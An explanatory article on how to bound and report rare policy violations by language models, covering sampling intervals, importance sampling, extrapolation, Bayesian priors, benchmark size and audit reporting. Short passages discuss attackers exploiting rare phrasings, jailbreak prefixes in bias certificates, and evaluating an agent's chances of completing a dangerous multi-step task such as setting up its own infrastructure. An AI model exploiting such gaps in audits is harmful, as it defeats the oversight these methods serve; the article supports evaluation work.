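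"Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or a failure rate of 0.001%, but the precise estimates the study highlights are for failure rates of about 0.01% to 0.1%. Where a model never failed, the researchers instead used the exact binomial limit, which is 0.00053% for a million clean trials and a two-sided 99% interval. The importance-sampling intervals rely on a normal approximation, and the study reports only settings in which 98% to 100% of repeated intervals contained the true rate. The researchers could check this because they had simulated a billion draws, but an auditor who doesn't know the true rate can't screen out settings where the intervals miss it too often.

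### Extending a trend from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from a set of test prompts to forecast how a model would behave across many more. They gave each test prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measured even when it is tiny and no reply in the test shows the behaviour. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values, on a scale where extreme values should follow one.

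In a made-up example, the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If the line holds, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst in 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵ and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻³·⁴, or 0.04%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sizes, 72% were that close and 34% were too low, so an auditor who used such a forecast as an upper bound would be wrong about a third of the time. The researchers left uncertainty estimates to later work and assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source.

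Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues mostly substituted the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the elicitation probabilities themselves with less computation by applying importance sampling to replies instead of prompts. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from this unsafe version and reweighted the results. A harmful reply that is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original counts as a hundredth of a violation.

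Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge, and the unsafe version must be able to produce every reply the original can. The main comparison with direct sampling left out prompts for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful reply, so it doesn't test the lowest estimates.

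An estimate for one prompt can also be very wrong for similar prompts. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated five-in-a-trillion probability of giving a harmful reply to one request about demeaning people. For a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning, the estimate was 0.15%, about 300 million times as high.

### Making the failure common, then working back

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combine amplification with extrapolation. Their October 2026 method applies when a developer has trained a model to make a failure rarer and still has the version from before that training. It has three steps:

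1. **Amplify.** At each token, the auditor compares the two versions' probabilities and pushes the model back in the direction it came from. A setting α controls how far. At α = −1 the result is the safer model, at 0 it is the earlier one, and above 0 it should fail more often than either.
2. **Locate.** The auditor generates unlabelled outputs at many settings and measures how far they have moved from the earlier model's. From this the auditor picks a setting, α*, where failures should be common but not yet near 100%.
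3. **Estimate.** The auditor labels about 1,000 outputs at α*. The token probabilities of the failed ones show how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. Extending that slope in a straight line gives the rate at any other setting:

rate at β = (rate at α*) × e^((β − α*) × slope)

In the paper's opening example, a model must write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.5, the rate for the safer model, 5.5 units away, would be 12% × e^(−8.25), or about 0.003%. This estimate is very sensitive to errors in the slope, since a slope 10% steeper would divide it by 2.3.

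Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on fixed coding prompts with versions of one model, Qwen3-8B. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Counting directly at such rates can require labelling hundreds of thousands of outputs. The method mainly saves labels, because its Locate step also has to generate outputs. For the shorter coding tasks, the researchers generated about 50,200 outputs and labelled 14,300.

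In their results, importance sampling also failed the way it did in the two-group example. For one longer task, none of the failing programs from the direct count appeared among the amplified model's failures. Reweighting the amplified batch gave an estimate of 1.3% of the direct count, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of it. The interval was narrow because it accounted only for sampling variation among the kinds of failure in the batch. The straight-line estimate for the same task was 1.31 times the direct count.

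The straight line can also be wrong, with one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. For five of the 12 targets in the longer tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio of estimate to direct count didn't include 1. The method assumes that the logarithm of the rate keeps changing at the same pace from α* to the real model, which the auditor can't confirm from labels at α*. The auditor also needs both versions' full token probabilities, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't get. Even with those probabilities, the result covers only the chosen prompts.

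### Adding up known violations

A lower bound needs no assumption about what the search missed. Nazeri and colleagues compute one for a single prompt by treating all possible replies as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of any opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the assistant starts a reply with "Sure" 1% of the time, then gives another customer's name 20% of the time, and then that customer's address 50% of the time. That opening has a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1%. Nothing later in the reply can undo the violation, so every reply with that opening is a violation and the full 0.1% counts toward the lower bound.

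The algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful openings it finds. It stops searching a branch once it finds a harmful opening, so no probability is counted twice. The total is therefore a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful reply, even if the search misses many harmful openings. The bound has no confidence level because it is a sum of known probabilities, not an estimate from a random sample. It requires correct labels and access to the model's token probabilities.

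In one experiment, the researchers asked a small Llama model for the best ways to rob a bank, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. At a temperature of 0.4, the proven lower bound on the rate of harmful replies was 1.34 in a million. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies, which gave an exact two-sided 95% interval from 0% to 10%. The lower bound disproves a claim that the model never answers harmfully. The true rate could be much higher than this bound, because the unexplored branches could contain much more harm, and the interval allows a rate about 75,000 times the lower bound.

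In principle, the auditor could use the same tree to get a guaranteed upper bound by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless replies and subtracting the total from 100%. But ordinary replies are long and varied. Even a 100-token reply in which every token had a 90% chance has a probability of only 0.003%, so the auditor would have to add up a huge number of replies before the bound fell much below 100%.

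## Does a passed audit prove compliance?

When the company's assistant passes an audit, people could take the result as support for three different claims:

1. No reply ever breaks the policy.
2. The violation rate is below the tolerated rate, p0.
3. The assistant passed a test that a system at or above p0 passes at most 5% of the time.

A clean sample directly supports only the third claim, and only if the auditor met the test's conditions. No sample can establish the first claim, though one confirmed violation refutes it. If the assistant leaked data once in the month's million replies, a sample of 3,000 would miss that reply 99.7% of the time. Even with 100 leaks, a rate of 0.01%, the sample would be clean about 74% of the time.

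The second claim is usually the one the company cares about. A clean sample is evidence for it, but the strength of the case depends on what the auditor knew beforehand.

### Confidence is not the probability of compliance

An assistant that passes an audit at 95% confidence can have less than a 95% probability of complying. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 assistants from different companies, of which 950 break the policy in 0.1% of replies and 50 never do. The auditor reads 2,995 replies from each assistant and passes those with no violations.

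All 50 perfect assistants pass, and so do about 5% of the others, or 47. About 49% of the 97 passes therefore go to assistants that violate the policy at a rate of 0.1%. All 97 companies get the same report, with a 95% upper bound just under 0.1%.

The bound was too low for only 47 of the 1,000 assistants, which is within its guaranteed 5% error rate. But all 47 errors were in clean audits, so once the auditor knows the audit was clean, the chance of an error is no longer 5%.

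The share of bad systems among those that pass depends on the mix that entered the audit:

| Share of audited systems with a 0.1% rate | Their share of passes if the rest have a rate of 0% | Their share of passes if the rest have a rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 18% |
| 90% | 31% | 67% |
| 95% | 49% | 81% |
| 99% | 83% | 96% |

The same arithmetic applies to screening for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even if the test is usually right about healthy people. Colquhoun (2014) used this analogy in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* to warn scientists about their own experiments. A P-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. According to *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, a P-value of 0.005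 carries a 3.4% risk of a false positive if the prior chance of a real effect was 50%, and a 24% risk if it was only 10%.

Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, denied that a particular interval contains the true value with the stated probability. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes his answer to that question as "obviously in the negative". He meant the interval as a rule of behaviour, under which people act as if the true value were inside and are rarely wrong in the long run. The statistician Bowley wondered at the time whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick", because it didn't give the probability people needed.

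Neyman's rule suits a regulator who audits hundreds of systems and wants to limit how often a bad one passes, but it is less helpful to a customer who wants to know about one company's assistant.

Experts often make the same mistake. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. More experienced people did no better. Some of the reviewed studies even marked the mistaken reading as correct. A company that publishes "95% confidence" without explaining it should therefore expect most readers to misunderstand it.

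### A probability of compliance needs a prior

To calculate the probability that the assistant complies, the auditor has to specify a prior distribution, which is how likely each violation rate was before the audit. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the chance of the audit's result at that rate, then rescales the products to add up to 1. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* points out that the prior is an assumption in addition to those behind the confidence interval.

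With a Beta prior the calculation is short. If the prior has parameters a and b, and the auditor finds k violations in n replies, the updated distribution is Beta with parameters a + k and b + n − k. A common choice is a = b = 1, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 2,995 clean replies, the probability that the rate is above 0.1% is then

0.999²⁹⁹⁶ = 5.0%

After the audit, the probability that the assistant's leak rate is below 0.1% is 95%, the same as the confidence level. This match probably makes the two easier to confuse, but it depends on a strange prior. Before the audit, that prior gives a 50% chance that the assistant leaks data in more than half its replies, and only a 0.1% chance that its rate is below 0.1%.

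In the example with 1,000 assistants, the chance of a rate below 0.1% started higher, at 5%, but a clean audit raised it only to 51%. A clean audit easily rules out rates like 10% or 50%, where the uniform prior puts most of its weight, but it is much weaker evidence against rates at or just above the limit, where the prior in the example put 95% of its weight.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) address this problem for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. When a test has few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which assessors often choose for mathematical convenience. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for a defensible partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is at most 0.01%". They then find the prior that fits this belief and gives the least favourable result.

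They prove that the least favourable prior puts all its weight on two rates. For a clean audit, these are the rate named in the belief, ε, and a rate just above the limit, p0. If θ is the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, then

probability of compliance ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)ⁿ]

With ε = 0.01%, p0 = 0.1% and 2,995 clean replies, a prior confidence of 80% that the rate is at most ε gives a probability of compliance of at least 98%. A prior confidence of 50% gives at least 94%, and 10% gives at least 62%. To claim a 95% probability of compliance, the company would have to show that, before the audit, an assistant like this one had a 56% chance of a rate of 0.01% or less. Access controls or a record of earlier releases might support such a belief. This is a better basis for a published probability than a uniform prior, because a critic can challenge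 the one belief the result depends on.

### How much evidence is a clean audit?

People who disagree about the prior can still agree on the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result changes the odds. Kaur calculates it for a clean test by comparing an unacceptable rate, p0, with an acceptable one, p1:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p0)/(1 − p1)]ⁿ

For low rates, this is close to e^(−n(p0 − p1)). The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many more violations the auditor would expect from a bad system than from a good one. That difference shrinks as the rates fall, so a clean result is weaker evidence.

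Kaur also calculates the false-certification probability, the chance that a system with a given violation rate produces no violations. This differs from the share of certified systems that are bad, which again requires a prior. The table applies both formulas to four sets of test prompts, with the acceptable rate set, as in Kaur, at half the unacceptable rate.

| Test set | Prompts | False certification at 1% | False certification at 0.1% | Clean result divides the odds of 1% against 0.5% by | Clean result divides the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by |
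|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73% | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 14 | 1.3 |
| SafetyBench (a subset) | 2,100 | practically nil | 12% | 39,000 | 2.9 |

(SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so only its size is relevant here.)

Kaur uses these figures to answer people who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless. Kaur accepts their criticisms of how laboratories use benchmarks but rejects that conclusion. At a harm rate of 1%, dividing the odds by ten takes 458 clean prompts, and AdvBench has enough. At 0.1% it takes 4,602, more than any of the eight sets Kaur reviewed contains. A benchmark can therefore be good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

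The sets are also better at bounding one model's rate than at comparing two models. If one model's rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Another part of Kaur's reply is less convincing. Kaur calculates that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean run on AdvBench is 1.4 times as strong evidence as a run with a single harmful answer. But both results favour the safer hypothesis. Over 520 prompts, a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers and one with a 0.5% rate would give between two and three, so even one is fewer than expected. A single harmful answer counts against the model only if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%, a change of direction that Kaur notes. Below 0.13%, it is stronger evidence than a clean run, so the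 critics are right that one failure is more informative than a clean benchmark when harm is that rare.

### How far do Kaur's assumptions matter?

Kaur's choice of an acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one has a large effect. The table shows how many clean replies it takes to divide the odds of a 0.1% rate by ten, for different acceptable rates:

| Acceptable rate | Clean replies needed |
|---|---|
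| 0% | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 2,558 |
| 0.05% | 4,602 |
| 0.09% | 23,004 |

The company should therefore say which two rates it is comparing. "Ten times less likely to be unsafe" means little without them.

Kaur's formula also requires independent trials. If clustering reduced AdvBench to the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts, as in the earlier example, a clean run would divide the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by roughly 2.2 instead of 14. Mislabelling weakens the evidence too. If the judge missed half the harmful answers, true rates of 1% and 0.5% would appear as flagged rates of 0.5% and 0.25%, and a clean run would divide the odds by only 3.7.

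The harm rates are assumptions, because laboratories publish few measured ones. Kaur calls the chosen rates defensible rather than authoritative. Their exact values don't change the broad conclusion that current benchmarks are large enough at 1% and too small at 0.01%.

Kaur's impossibility result assumes that an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials. With that many, a clean result can't even halve the odds when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%. With a million trials, that threshold falls to 0.00014%. Kim and colleagues used a million trials in their study of school mathematics, but a computer can mark such answers with little risk of error. Judging whether a reply reveals someone's personal data is harder, so a cap on trials of this kind seems reasonable for now.

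### What an average hides

The violation rate is an average over all replies. Suppose customers who write in Polish receive 5,000 of the month's million replies, and 10% of those leak personal data. The overall rate is 0.05%, and an audit of 3,000 replies would be clean about 22% of the time. If a group receives a share g of all replies, the overall bound, u, limits its rate only to

u/g

For these customers, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.0998%/0.005, or about 20%. A clean audit is therefore very weak evidence about the service they get. The company needs a separate sample from each group it wants to reassure.

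An average over test prompts can hide a single prompt that nearly always fails. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own Beta distribution and updated it with repeated replies. They tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests, and it refused most of them more than 95% of the time. But there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. An attacker could send that request repeatedly and get a harmful answer almost every time.

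Attackers look for rare requests that make a system violate its policy. NIST notes that adversaries keep seeking new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. Suppose an odd phrasing makes the company's assistant leak data half the time, but only one customer message in a million contains it. The phrasing causes a leak about once every two months, so practically no audit will detect it. An attacker who discovers it gets a leak in about half of their attempts. A random sample of customer messages therefore can't bound the success rate of an attacker who chooses what to send.

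Attackers can also try many times and build on partial success. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences for an AI agent that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators often start the agent at each milestone separately and count its successes.

Suppose an agent must pass four milestones, and each attempt at one succeeds 1% of the time. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance is 1.8%, because it needs only four successes in 100 attempts.

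The same test record can therefore support very different claims. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that if an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, its chance of completing the task is at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence. This bound covers campaigns of up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Both claims depend on the untested assumption that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the evaluators' prepared starting points.

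The rate also gives every violation the same weight. One reply that printed the records of all 50,000 customers would count as a single violation, a rate of 0.0001%, and a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss it. A bound of 998 violations limits the total harm only if the harm from each violation is also limited. If the assistant can open just one customer's record at a time, 998 leaks expose at most 998 records, but if it can open the whole database, a single leak could expose all 50,000. Restricting the assistant's access would reduce this risk more than a larger sample would.

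A bound on the violation rate during the audited period also does not limit the rate after the system's behaviour changes, as Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

### Certificates for a stated set of prompts

An audit can make a strong claim about a narrow population if it defines that population precisely. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. Their method, LLMCert-B, checks whether a model's answers treat groups differently when the prompts differ only in a person's gender or race. It runs this check 50 times, each time adding a new random prefix to the prompts and recording whether the answers are biased. The exact two-sided 95% interval bounds the probability of unbiased answers.

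A short computer program defines how to draw each prefix, so the population is clear and anyone can sample from it. In one version the prefixes are random tokens. In another they are mixtures of known jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. On prompts about professions, the average bounds for two of the models were:

| Model | Probability of unbiased answers, random prefixes | Probability of unbiased answers, jailbreak mixtures |
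|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% to 100% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-4 | 92% to 100% | 80% to 96% |

With random prefixes, the two models look equally good, so quoting only that column as a certificate of fairness would hide how badly Mistral did with jailbreaks. Chaudhary and colleagues state that their certificates describe average behaviour over the chosen prefixes, not the worst case.

The small sample also limits the claim. Fifty unbiased results out of 50 give a lower limit of 93%, so even a perfect run is consistent with bias in 7% of cases. The certificate also bounds the rate at which an automatic detector finds bias, rather than the rate of bias itself. On the prompts about professions, the detector agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases. That disagreement could easily matter more than the random error that the interval covers.

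### How should the company word its claim?

For the clean monthly audit, the company could write:

The auditor checked a random sample of 3,000 of the 1,000,000 replies that version 4.2 of the assistant sent to customers in November 2026. The auditor found none that revealed another customer's personal data. Assuming that the log is complete and the labels are correct, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on that month's violation rate is 0.0998%, or 998 replies.

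The sentence is long because each part limits the claim. "Our assistant protects your data, with 95% confidence" would leave out the population, the count and the assumptions, and suggest a probability that nobody has calculated. If the company publishes a probability of compliance, it should print the prior next to it.

The report behind the sentence should contain at least these fields:

| Field | Entry for the company's audit |
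|---|---|
| Policy | No reply may reveal another customer's personal data (full wording attached) |
| System | Version 4.2, with its instructions, filters and temperature |
| Population | All replies to customers in November 2026 |
| Trial unit | One reply |
| Sampling frame | The full log of 1,000,000 replies, with none missing |
| Selection | Random draw, after the company had committed to the log |
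| Plan | Tolerated rate 0.1%, 95% confidence, no violations allowed, registered before 1 November |
| Result | 0 violations in 3,000 replies |
| Clustering | None, because the auditor drew each reply separately |
| Judge | Two trained reviewers, with no allowance for missed violations |
| Bound | 0.0998%, exact, one-sided |
| Other audits | No earlier or abandoned audit of the same month |

If the reviewers had caught only 40 of 50 known violations in a trial, allowing for their misses would raise the upper bound on the assistant's violation rate to 0.185%, and that alone would make the assistant fail.

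Many of these fields also appear in Kaur's reporting template, which adds the likelihood ratio and the threshold from the loss-ratio rule. When evaluators suspect that a kind of harm is too rare for a feasible test, the template requires them to state that clean results can't certify its absence and to report the other evidence they rely on. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar document for the context of an audit, to accompany the model and system cards in which developers describe their systems.

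Published results often lack basic numbers. In nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one exact count with its denominator, presumably Claude 2's 4 flagged prompts out of 328. None of the documents gave enough information about clustering to interpret such a count. Later documents may be better, and the rates that Williams and colleagues published for ChatGPT are much more detailed.

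Results outside safety have the same problem. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) tried to check 16 published claims about models that developers had shrunk to run more cheaply, and could not assess five. Four of the five lacked a necessary input, such as the sample size or a baseline, or had their main evidence only in a chart without readable numbers. Two of those four are among the most cited results in the field.
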